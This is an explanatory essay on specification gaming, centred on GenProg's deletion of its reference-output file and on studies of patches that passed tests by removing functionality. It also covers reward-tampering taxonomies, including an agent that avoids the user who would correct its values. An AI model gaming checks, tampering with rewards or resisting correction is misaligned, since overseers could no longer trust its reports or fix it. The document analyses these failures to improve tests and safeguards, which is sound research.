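# Specification gaming by agents that delete or alter their environment

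## What specification gaming is and how the cases were collected

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that meets the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. Computer systems have done the equivalent for decades. Some do it by interfering with what measures their success, such as by deleting the file that holds the correct answers, crashing the opponent they should have beaten, or rewriting the test.

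In an experiment that Popov and colleagues published in 2017, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The *agent* is the system that chooses what the arm does. Its *environment* is everything its actions can affect, including the arm, the table and the blocks, but also any files, simulator or checking code within its reach. The *action space* is the set of actions the agent can take, here the movements of the arm and its gripper, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to pick one in each situation. The *checker* turns the outcome into a score, and may be a person, another model or, as in this case, code. The code measured the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block, and that height determined the *reward*.

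In reinforcement learning, the agent starts by acting roughly at random, and training then changes its policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Training increases the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r_t is the reward at step t of an attempt that lasts T steps. This sum does not include anything the designer had in mind but left out of the reward.

The designers of the Lego task wanted the agent to stack a red block on a blue one, but they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. That height is a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for what the designer wants. The bottom face is at height zero when the red block lies on the table the right way up, and one block's height above the table when the red block sits on the blue one. Turning the red block upside down on the table also raises its bottom face to about one block's height. The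 agent flipped the block, which earned nearly as much reward as stacking it and required none of the gripping, lifting and aligning. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

The same scheme covers systems that don't use reinforcement learning. Many of the oldest cases come from *evolutionary search*, which Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The computer keeps a population of candidates, which may be programs, robot controllers or whole simulated bodies. It scores each one with a *fitness function*, copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards others, and repeats. For a legged robot, the fitness function might be the distance it walks before it falls. The population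 changes from one generation to the next, so no candidate has to learn during its trial. Each controller is a policy, and the fitness function is the checker. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall and stiff and toppled over, because falling moved them across the ground quickly. Sims had to let each creature settle before the measurement began, which released the energy stored in its height.

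These terms also apply to language-model agents, which are models trained on large amounts of text and then connected to tools such as a command line or a file editor. The policy is how the model turns the text so far (the task, its earlier commands and the computer's replies) into its next command. The action space is far larger than a robot arm's because it includes nearly anything a person could type at a keyboard. The environment is a set of files and running programs, which may well include the tests that determine whether the task counts as done. Developers usually train these models further with reinforcement learning on skills such as mathematics and coding, so reward is also part of their training.

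Different methods can arrive at the same tricks. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Sims's falling towers with closely related bodies produced in a 2019 reinforcement-learning experiment by David Ha. It also compares a six-legged robot with a simulated humanoid that Batra and colleagues trained to move. An evolutionary algorithm found a way for the robot to travel upside down without using its feet. The humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. A quirk of one algorithm would not explain such pairs, since the algorithms have little in common except that they favour attempts that score highly.

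The definition is awkward because it depends on what somebody intended. In 2016 DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake but that helped it win the game. Nobody calls that gaming, because AlphaGo was meant to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues put such welcome surprises on the same spectrum as the flipped block, which is a failure only for someone who wanted a stack, and concede that no objective method separates them. They add that a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a score may reasonably count a loophole as a success.

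### Flawed scores and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues sort cases by where the fault lay. In some, the score was wrong, so the agent could follow the rules and score well without doing what the designers intended. In others, the score was reasonable, but a bug or a missing rule in the environment let the agent skip the difficult part of the task. Designers can fix the first kind by rewriting the score, and the second by fixing the bug or writing down constraints they had left out because a human player would have respected them anyway.

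The best-known example of a flawed score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement-learning agent that the company trained on this score, assuming it would reflect success in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after being knocked over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way up the track, but still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than anyone can score by completing the course in the normal way.

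The agent altered nothing that affected the measurement. It deleted no files and didn't rely on a bug, and the game counted its points correctly. OpenAI responded by suggesting research directions rather than a patch for the boat. Agents could learn to imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish the race, or people could give feedback on the agent's behaviour. Agents could also train on many similar games, which might give them a common-sense idea of what a race is for.

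Even so, the score alone does not explain the circling. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably would not have learned to circle on a track without the lagoon, or with the targets placed a little differently. Giving points for targets along a path is a sensible way to encourage an agent to follow the path, as long as the targets don't reappear. The reward and the environment specify the task together, so the boundary between the two kinds of fault is fuzzy.

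Two of their other cases could be classified either way. Baker and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground that at first had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, learned to grab a piece of wall and run away with it indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The designers enclosed the playground, which changed the environment, and added a penalty for leaving it, which changed the score. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before, so that it would explore. It stopped in the first town, beside animated water and flowers whose changing pixels kept registering as new screens. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty, which changed the score, but a version of the game with still water would presumably have worked too, and so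 might giving the agent a coarser description of the scene instead of raw pixels.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid the sorting problem by using "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment. They also point out that designers often assume, without noticing, that the agent's actions cannot affect the specification itself. In their view, this assumption holds for an agent in a sandboxed simulator, sealed off from the rest of the machine, but fails in the real world, where reward functions are stored on computers and preferences are in people's heads. They call interference with either one *reward tampering*. But many programs are not sandboxed. They run on the same machine as the code that tests them and have permission to change the same files, so the assumption can fail long before deployment.

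### Accidents are something else

Agents also destroy things by mistake. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but leads to a folder somewhere else, so a careless command to delete the junction can empty the folder it leads to.

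This is not specification gaming, although it looks more destructive than anything the boat did, because the missing files didn't raise the agent's score on any check. It is also not specification gaming when an agent wipes a company's live database after mistaking it for a test copy, because the deletion brings the task no nearer completion by any measure.

Damage counts as specification gaming rather than an ordinary mistake when it raises the agent's score, whatever the agent's motives, if it has any. In one case, a random mutation led an evolved program to delete the files of correct answers, and the checker gave it a perfect score. This counted as gaming even though a mutation has no motive. As agents improve, they should make fewer mistakes such as confusing one folder with another, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that gaming can increase, because a very good learning algorithm may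 find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed.

### Three collections of anecdotes

Much of the early evidence of specification gaming circulated as stories that researchers told one another. Three collections have since recorded many of these stories.

Lehman and colleagues sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 of them as what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors, so the collection is an unusually direct source. The collection also covers more than gaming. One group of anecdotes involves badly specified fitness functions, and another involves evolution that exploited bugs in simulators or hardware. The rest describe results that were better than anyone had expected or that resembled something in biology.

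Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public spreadsheet in April 2018 with 30 examples, many of them from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Anyone can propose an entry through a form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition. The list had about 60 entries by 2020, and a copy stored in April 2024 under the title *Specification Gaming Examples* is about as long. Each row gives a short description, the original source and usually the person who pointed it out. The sources vary a good deal in quality. Many are published papers, but one is a bug report about a robot arm that moved the table instead of sliding the block, and another is a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumper sensors.

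Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman, Clune and Krakovna, wrote their collection as a sequel to the one from 2018. To find anecdotes, they advertised on social media and through their own networks, and wrote directly to researchers who had once told them a good story, sometimes in conversation at a conference. They gathered 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Ten come from the public record and 16 count as newly documented. "Newly documented" is a little generous, because it covers AlphaGo's famous move, for which a DeepMind researcher added a new recollection, and an image-translation case that was already on Krakovna's list. Twelve of the 26 are in the chapter on reward hacking, although gaming also appears in later chapters. The collection concentrates on surprises that came up during other work and mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model will misbehave.

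Adding the three totals would count some cases more than once. At least a dozen rows in the 2024 copy of the spreadsheet are credited to Lehman and colleagues, and at least five of the anecdotes in Dharna and colleagues, including the boat and the hide-and-seek players, also appear in the spreadsheet.

Careful retellings also get some details wrong. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI used it through Universe, its own software for training agents on many kinds of program. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a "shaping reward", the usual term for extra points that designers add to guide learning, but the reward was the game's ordinary score. Neither error changes the main point of the story, but both would matter to someone trying to work out whose decision had gone wrong, so the first-hand account is the better source for that question.

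Anecdotes are good evidence for some purposes. One well-documented case is enough to show that a behavior is possible. A detailed account also shows how the agent earned its score and which fix stopped it, which is most of what a designer needs to look for the same flaw elsewhere. When the same trick appears under unrelated methods, as with the falling creatures, it is hard to attribute to one programmer's carelessness.

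The collections are nearly useless for estimating how often agents game their tasks, because nobody recorded how many experiments ran in the same years without incident. The ratio of 32 to 90 compares stories printed with stories submitted. A case reaches print only if the designer notices it, finds it worth telling, and hears about the call for submissions, and the editors then prefer it to others. Publicity alone can change the number of cases. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post about Krakovna's list, mentions a run of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention".

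These filters bias the collections in different directions. Funny and startling cases are the most likely to be included, so the collections may make gaming look more ingenious than it typically is. Dull cases and undetected ones are left out, so the true number could be much higher. Lehman and colleagues add that scientific papers tend to report the final, successful experiment as if it had been the only one, and that researchers see an exploited bug as a nuisance on the way to that result. They consider the phenomenon common knowledge among experienced practitioners. Their testimony is valuable because they run these experiments professionally, but 32 selected stories cannot establish that claim, or the statement by Dharna and colleagues that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI".

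Lehman and colleagues suggested a survey to find out how often practitioners are surprised. This would be an improvement, but it would measure surprise, which depends as much on what the researcher expected as on what the program did. Measuring the rate of gaming requires a fixed set of tasks, a definition of what counts as gaming, and a record of every attempt, including the uneventful ones. Recent tests of language-model agents have begun to supply all three.

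## Deleting the expected answer so that an empty output passes

The evolved program that deleted its files of correct answers came from GenProg, a system that repairs bugs in other programs by evolutionary search. A user gives GenProg a faulty program and some tests. *Positive tests* cover what the program already does correctly and must keep doing, while *negative tests* expose the bug, so the faulty program fails them. GenProg searches through altered copies of the program, called variants, and stops as soon as one passes every test.

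Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg* (2012), describe the version for programs written in C. Each mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of some other statement after it, or swaps two statements. GenProg invents no code of its own, so whatever it inserts has to come from elsewhere in the same program. It mostly changes statements that run during a negative test but not during the positive ones, since the bug is probably among them. The fitness of a variant P is a weighted count of the tests it passes:

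fitness(P) = W₊ × (positive tests passed) + W₋ × (negative tests passed)

In the 2012 experiments, W₊ was 1 and W₋ was 10. With five positive tests and one negative test, the faulty program therefore scores 5. A perfect repair scores 15, but so does any other variant that passes all six tests.

Unlike many modern coding agents, GenProg cannot edit the tests. But it has to run each variant to test it, and a running program can change files.

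### A missing file that counted as a match

One of GenProg's designers told the story on a single slide: Weimer, in the 2013 talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. The tests compared a file called your-output.txt, which held whatever the variant had printed, with trusted-output.txt, which held the *reference answer*, the stored correct output. GenProg's fix was to delete trusted-output.txt and output nothing. It worked like this:

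1. The test ran the variant and saved its output in your-output.txt.
2. While it was running, the variant deleted trusted-output.txt. It printed nothing, so your-output.txt was empty.
3. The test compared an empty file with a missing one, found no difference, and counted a pass.

An ordinary file comparison would report an error at the third step, so something in the test must have hidden the error. Weimer does not give the script, but either of two common mistakes would hide it. The script might treat a file it cannot open as empty, so that only an empty output matches. Or it might count the differences that a comparison tool prints. When a file is missing, such a tool typically sends an error message through a separate channel and prints no differences, so the count is zero whatever the variant's output was.

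A fuller account by Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer and two others who worked on GenProg, fits the miscounting script better. The fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to the target output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, but when the researchers looked at them, they were still plainly broken. One program had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the test function then gave perfect scores to it and all its peers. If the test function had merely treated missing files as empty, the peers would also have had to print nothing to get perfect scores.

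The other variants' scores improved even though they hadn't deleted anything. All the variants evidently shared one set of target files, and nothing restored the files between tests, so one program's deletion changed every variant's score. After that, a variant's fitness depended little on what its own code did, and the original faulty program would presumably have scored perfectly too. This also made the cause harder to find, because most of the programs with suspicious scores contained no code that deleted the files.

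The incident happened in a version of GenProg that worked on assembly code, the low-level instructions into which a compiler translates a program. Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) as the source. That paper does not describe the incident, but it does explain how such a thing could happen. Mutations copied, deleted and swapped instructions without any safety checks, so a variant could execute arbitrary code. Many variants corrupted their own memory, and Linux shut them down. Others ignored the usual signals to stop. Schulte and colleagues ran everything inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and set a time limit of eight seconds. They also dropped two programs from the experiment because their test set-ups did not isolate badly behaved variants well enough.

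A virtual machine protects the computer outside it, but a variant running inside can still delete reference answers stored there unless those files are read-only.

Both accounts come from people who worked on the system. They involve text files and an evolutionary search, not a database or an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

### Passing by doing less

Several repairs passed their tests by leaving work undone, and the most drastic one deleted the reference answer. Weimer compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub when told to, then points out that nobody mentioned washing.

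When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair always output an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. A complete test would also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

Another case came from GenProg's first day, on a small web server called nullhttpd. Browsers send a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit data, such as a completed form. A POST request states the length of its data, and nullhttpd used that number without checking it, so an attacker who gave a negative length could overflow the server's memory and take control of the server. GenProg's repair stopped the attack by removing POST altogether. The repair still passed the five positive tests, such as fetching the home page, because they evidently made no use of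 POST. Only the negative test therefore reached the statements that handled POST, and GenProg was more likely to change statements that only the negative test reached.

Weimer reports that adding a sixth test produced a high-quality repair. The six positive tests that Le Goues and colleagues used in 2012 include POST requests, and the repair they describe sends POST data through another function in the same server, which does check the length. With the 2012 weights, a server without POST would score 15 out of 16 on those tests, far above the faulty original's 6 but no longer enough to end the search.

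The sorting and web-server repairs changed only the program under test, but the PHP case also involved a problem in the test code. GenProg was trying to repair the interpreter that runs scripts written in the programming language PHP. One of its fixes made the interpreter crash every time, which the tests recorded as a pass. Weimer attributed this to two pieces of test code that interpreted a number differently. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) prints the lines responsible.

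On Unix systems, a single number describes how a program ended. Its upper eight bits hold the exit code, which is 0 for success, and its lower bits show whether the operating system killed the program. GenProg's code extracted the exit code by shifting the number eight bits to the right. A test script that reports a failure with exit code 1 gives the number 256, which the shift turns into 1. A script killed for an illegal memory access typically gives 11, which the shift turns into 0, the code for success.

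Qi and colleagues found another weakness in the same set-up. The PHP developers had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran that script on the patched interpreter. A bad patch could therefore make the script exit with code 0 even though a test had failed.

GenProg also got around a limit on processor time, which its designers had set to catch infinite loops. Some of the program variants it generated slept forever, which uses no processor time, so they never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time catches such programs.

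Weimer's list also includes accidents. Some variants killed the command shell that had started them. Others used up memory until Linux began killing programs, sometimes including GenProg. Still others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, which provided their cloud computers, warned the developers that they looked like spammers. None of this seems to have raised a variant's score, so, like the deletion of the 48,000 files, it isn't specification gaming.

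### How many of the repairs were deletions

Anecdotes like these don't show how often GenProg failed. In 2012 its designers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source programs, including PHP, Python and the image library libtiff. To check this result, Qi and colleagues applied each of the 414 patches behind it, ran the patched program on the test inputs, and compared its outputs with the correct ones. They called a patch *plausible* if it gave the correct output for every test input. GenProg should have accepted only plausible patches, but just 110 of the 414 were plausible.

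Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, so a tool that produced the wrong image and then exited normally would pass. This let through 137 patches that gave wrong outputs. Qi and colleagues believed that libtiff's developers had written these scripts. The scripts were probably adequate for testing changes made by people, who rarely try to fix an image tool by making it exit without an error. For PHP, the paper gives two different totals, 196 patches and 167, but on either count only 29 were plausible, and those covered 5 of the 28 PHP defects that GenProg had supposedly fixed.

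Qi and colleagues then analyzed each plausible patch. Many looked complicated, but 104 of the 110 had the same effect as a single deletion, either removing one statement or block of code or inserting one command to return or exit early. Only five patches were correct, and they fixed 2 of the 105 defects. For every plausible but incorrect patch, the researchers wrote a test that the patch failed.

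Two related systems gave similar results. RSRepair replaces GenProg's evolution with random search, and 37 of its 44 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion. The same was true of 22 of the 27 plausible patches from AE, which tries its candidates in a fixed order. Evolution was therefore not the cause of the deletions. All three systems rearranged existing code and accepted any patch that passed much the same tests.

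Typically, one test exposed a bug in some feature and no other test used that feature, so a patch could pass by removing it. Some patches damaged the ability of gzip, a compression program, to decompress files. Others deleted a faulty safety check in libtiff instead of correcting it, which reopened an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. GenProg's designers, Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, had played down this risk in *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (2013), writing that in their experience a patch was more likely to lose functionality than to introduce a new vulnerability. That comparison may well be true, but the libtiff patches did both, because the functionality they removed was a security check.

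To see how much of GenProg's success deletion could explain, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that can do almost nothing else. Kali can remove a statement, make a function return early, or fix an if-condition so that it is always true or always false. This left it fewer than 1,700 candidate patches for each defect it managed to patch, and it usually found one that passed within tens of minutes. Their counts for the four systems are:

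| System | Defects attempted | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

The column of plausible patches puts GenProg at a slight disadvantage, because GenProg ran with faulty test scripts and could stop at a patch that the corrected scripts used for Kali would have rejected. But Kali had a disadvantage too, because it searched the whole program, whereas GenProg needed someone to specify which source file to patch. The column of correct patches is harder to explain by these differences. Kali could write no new logic, yet it fixed at least as many defects as systems that could copy in code from elsewhere.

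Deletion is sometimes the correct fix. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the programs' developers had also deleted an if-statement. But the patches that broke gzip passed the tests too, so passing did not show that a patch was correct. Qi and colleagues thought Kali was useful for locating bugs, because its patches often changed the same lines as the developers' own, but they did not recommend it for producing finished repairs.

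### Asking whether a useless program could pass

Weimer explained the bad repairs by saying that a repair is only as good as the weaker of the repair technique and the test suite. Most of the designers' responses aimed to improve the tests.

The earliest safeguard was what Weimer called a sanity check. Before searching for a repair, GenProg confirms that the original program compiles, passes every positive test and fails every negative one. If the faulty program passes the test for its own bug, the test is broken. Weimer says this check caught a large share of the team's early difficulties in reproducing bugs. But a check at the start cannot catch a file that disappears during the search. Repeating the check at the end would probably have exposed the deleted reference answers, because the original program's test results would have changed without them.

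Weimer also proposed three questions to ask of any test:

- Can the empty program pass it?
- Can an infinite loop pass it?
- Can a program that always crashes pass it?

The talk gives two examples of inadequate tests. One passes any program that finishes within ten seconds, including one that does nothing or crashes immediately. The other passes any program whose output does not contain a certain bad string, so a program can pass by printing nothing. Asking the questions would also have exposed the flaws in the sorting test, which an empty program passes, and the PHP tests, which a program can pass by crashing.

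The comparison with trusted-output.txt would still have looked fine, because a program that prints nothing, crashes or never finishes will fail it as long as that file exists and isn't empty. The three questions are based on the assumption that the program under test leaves the test's own files alone. Catching this exploit would have required a fourth question about whether a program could pass by changing something the test depends on.

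The questions don't help much with nullhttpd either. Each of its five tests may have been sound, in that no empty or crashing server could pass it, but none of them covered POST. Finding a gap like that means comparing the whole set of tests with everything the program is supposed to do.

### Whether more tests help

Weimer said that additional tests led to better repairs for both nullhttpd and the sorting program. Qi and colleagues tried the same remedy on the larger collection. They corrected the faulty test scripts, added the tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg with the same random seeds wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, and all 13 were plausible but incorrect. When they added two more tests to expose those patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

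Weimer's minimum applies to both reports and helps reconcile them. Better tests raise the quality of a repair only until the technique becomes the limit. In nullhttpd, a correct length check already existed in another function, so once POST had to work, GenProg could find a real repair by reusing that code. Most of the 105 defects had no such convenient fix. Qi and colleagues point to SPR, a later repair system that could express correct patches for 20 of them, and GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. They also note that most defects came with a single negative test. The faulty program already passed every other test, so GenProg had no intermediate scores to guide it toward a complete repair. Under those conditions, stronger tests can only turn a false repair into no repair, which is still an improvement because a user can see at once that a run with no patch has failed.

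Researchers still disagree about what counts as a good repair. Qi and colleagues also examined the patches from GenProg's first two papers, published in 2009. They judged the patches for 9 of the 11 defects incorrect, and the only two they accepted were for example programs of under 30 lines. Nullhttpd was one of the 11 and has 5,575 lines, so they evidently rejected its published patch. Le Goues and colleagues had written that their nullhttpd repair removed the vulnerability and kept the functionality people wanted.

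*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), by Smith, Barr, Le Goues and colleagues, provides evidence that better tests do help. The researchers collected 998 faulty programs that students in a beginners' course had submitted for six small assignments. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, from a correct solution. GenProg or RSRepair used one set to build a patch, and the researchers then judged the patch on the other.

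This design catches patches that pass only the tests used to build them, a failure that Smith and colleagues call *overfitting*, after the machine-learning term for doing well on training data but badly on new data. Patches often broke functions that the first set of tests had covered poorly. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. But patches were better when the test suite exercised more of the program, and when the tools used the instructor's tests instead of the generated ones.

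Small programs with thorough tests are a favourable setting for repair tools, which may be why Smith and colleagues saw an improvement where Qi and colleagues saw patches disappear. The tools did no worse than the students, who also overfitted. The students never saw the tests, only how many their program had passed, and could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline.

### When a deletion is good enough

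In their 2025 retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's designers (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues) concede that tests describe only part of what a program should do, so it is always possible to build a program that passes them and still fails the full, unwritten specification. Relying on tests alone was controversial when they began. It has since become the usual practice, and researchers who build repair systems from language models also use tests to judge the results.

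The retrospective does defend some deletions. Later studies usually compare a generated patch with the developers' own, a standard it considers probably too strict. In its example, attackers could crash the directory server openldap with a malformed request. GenProg removed the whole loop that handled large request tags, which limited the server to 127 tags. The developers kept the loop and corrected the faulty check inside it. Since openldap defines only about 30 tags, the two versions behave identically in practice.

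The objection carries some weight against Qi and colleagues, but less than it might seem, because they required a patch to behave correctly rather than match the developers' text, and they backed each rejection with a failing test. A failing test can still involve a case that no real user would encounter, such as a request with tag number 128 in openldap. But that would not excuse a patch that leaves a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files.

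Le Goues and colleagues also recall an experiment in which GenProg repaired a web server while it was in use. The server ran a version of PHP that attackers could exploit through a text-replacement function, and GenProg's patch disabled the replacement of single characters. The researchers replayed 12,000 past PHP requests on the patched server. The share of results that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that losing a feature may be acceptable when the vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available. The replay measured the harm to only one site's visitors, and the patch would have been noticeable immediately on a site that relied on replacing single characters.

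They had originally expected GenProg to suggest patches to programmers, not to install them by itself, and a wrong patch does less harm in that role. The retrospective cites a 2024 study in which programmers received suggested repairs while debugging. Compared with having only the tests, correct suggestions greatly improved their chances of fixing the bug, while overfitted suggestions lowered them by a smaller amount.

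## Why a destructive shortcut is often easier to find than a real solution

GenProg gave perfect scores to broken programs because the scores also depended on a stored answer, the output file, and the script that compared the two.

Most automatically scored tasks have this structure. When the agent has finished, its environment is in some final state, and the checker computes the score from that state:

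score = C(M(y), r)

Here y is the work the agent produced, M is the means by which the checker observes that work (a camera, say, or a file), r is the reference answer, and C is the comparison that produces the number. Designers usually think of y as the only part that can vary. If the agent's actions can also reach the other parts, there are four ways to get a high score. For GenProg's tests, they would look like this:

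- Produce the right output (y). The variant fixes the bug and prints the correct text.
- Change the reference answer (r). The variant deletes trusted-output.txt, as one really did, or overwrites it with its own output.
- Change what the checker observes (M). The variant copies trusted-output.txt over your-output.txt, so the checker reads text that the variant never computed.
- Change the checker (C). The variant rewrites the comparison script so that it always reports a match.

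A real solution requires much more information than a destructive shortcut. To print the correct output for every input, a program must contain the right logic, and very few of the possible edits will produce it. To delete the reference answer, the program only needs the file's name, not its contents. Destruction also requires less precision. One wrong digit in the output fails a test, but the program can make the reference file useless by deleting it, emptying it or moving it anywhere else.

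The destructive shortcut works only if the checker counts damage as success. If the test script had treated a missing reference file as a failure, deleting the file would have received no reward and the search would have discarded that strategy.

### Tampering with the rule or with the evidence

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides reward tampering into two kinds. *Reward function tampering* changes the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. For instance, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. *Input tampering* gives the rule false information. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car discovers a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have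 reached its destination, so it stops driving.

They illustrate reward function tampering with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ, the reward value for one type of object, is either +1 or −1. The designer wants diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with values that wrongly reward rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects them. Two other squares each hold one of the values, and stepping on either square flips the sign of its value. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both values to +1 and collect both diamonds and rocks. One diamond and two rocks in the goal area then give a reward of 3 per step, although under the intended values they would give −1.

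In the version with input tampering, the reward depends on the only four squares the agent can see at a time. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. It fills all four squares with them, walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward without moving a real diamond.

In the formula, changing C is reward function tampering and changing M is input tampering. The boat that circled the lagoon did neither. Deleting the reference answer is reward function tampering if the stored answer is part of the rule, as θ is, but input tampering if the answer is one of two files that the rule reads. Everitt and colleagues accept that the classification depends on which part of the environment we treat as the reward function, and on what the designer took for granted. For someone trying to prevent the deletion, knowing which file to protect matters more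 than the classification.

Under one analysis, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. The analysis mainly concerned future systems, on the view that the reinforcement-learning agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. But both conditions can hold for a system that cannot plan. For example, GenProg's mutations were random, and selection needed only one that happened to remove the right files.

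One solution, traced to work by Schmidhuber in 2007, is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, not the one it would have after tampering. GenProg could similarly score every variant against a copy of the reference answers made before the search began. Judging plans this way removes the reason to tamper, but it can also give the agent a reason to resist correction. On the grid, an agent that foresees how new values would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while one that plans as if its values would never change has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

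### Which solution a search finds first

Suppose that a search tries random edits to a program and stops at the first one that passes the tests. Each edit has a probability of 0.0001 of solving the task and a probability of 0.01 of deleting the reference answer, and no edit does both. These numbers are only illustrative. Edits that do neither just use up time, so the chance that the deletion comes first is its share of all the edits that pass:

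0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.99

Suppose a random search stops at the first edit that passes, and that it takes 100 edits on average to find a deletion and 10,000 to find a real solution. A bigger computer doesn't improve the odds of finding the solution first, because it only runs the same search faster. Making both kinds of edit ten times rarer doesn't change the odds, because only the ratio matters. To give the solution an even chance, the designer would have to make the deletion a hundred times rarer or the solution a hundred times more common.

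Letting the search continue would not help much either. In 10,000 edits it would find about 100 deletions and one solution, all with the same perfect score, and someone would still have to identify the solution among them.

A reinforcement-learning agent that starts by acting at random is often more likely to find a shortcut than a real solution, because the shortcut takes fewer steps. In the small simulated house in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), hiding dirt under a rug takes one action once the agent is standing on it, while disposing of it properly takes a series of actions. With six actions to choose from, a random agent picks a given action one time in six, but it produces a given sequence of ten actions only about once in 60 million attempts. Many different sequences may work, which improves the odds,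 but a long sequence is still much harder to find by chance.

A real search can have more guidance than this. If the checker gives partial credit for each step towards a solution, the search can keep the steps it has found and doesn't have to discover the whole solution at once. GenProg got little partial credit because it usually had only one failing test to fix. Long and Rinard (2016) report in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* that GenProg and its close relatives searched no better than chance in practice.

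### Why more tests may not help

The obvious response to a false pass is to add more tests. To see what this does, add a third kind of edit to the example, one that leaves the tests' files alone and is simply wrong, but passes by luck. Suppose that 2 percent of edits pass a single test in this way, and that each additional test catches half of those that remain. The chances of each kind of edit being the first to pass are then:

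| Kind of edit | Probability per try | First to pass, with 1 test | First to pass, with 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but passes by luck | 0.02, halved by each extra test | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| Deletes the reference answers | 0.01 | 33.2% | 98.8% |
| Solves the task | 0.0001 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Ten more tests nearly eliminate the lucky edits and triple the chance of a real solution, but further tests of the same kind cannot raise that chance above 1 in 101. A program that leaves the files in place has to pass each test separately, while a single deletion passes every test that relies on the deleted files, whether there are 11 tests or 1,100.

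Adding tests can make the deletion more likely to be found before a real solution if each test requires a new feature. Suppose that a random edit has a 1 in 100 chance of making the deletion and a 1 in 10 chance of getting each feature right. It gets four features right with a probability of 0.0001 and five with a probability of 0.00001, so the fifth feature raises the chance that the deletion is found first from 99 to 99.9 percent. A test helps if it depends on something the deletion cannot reach, such as a copy of the answers on another machine.

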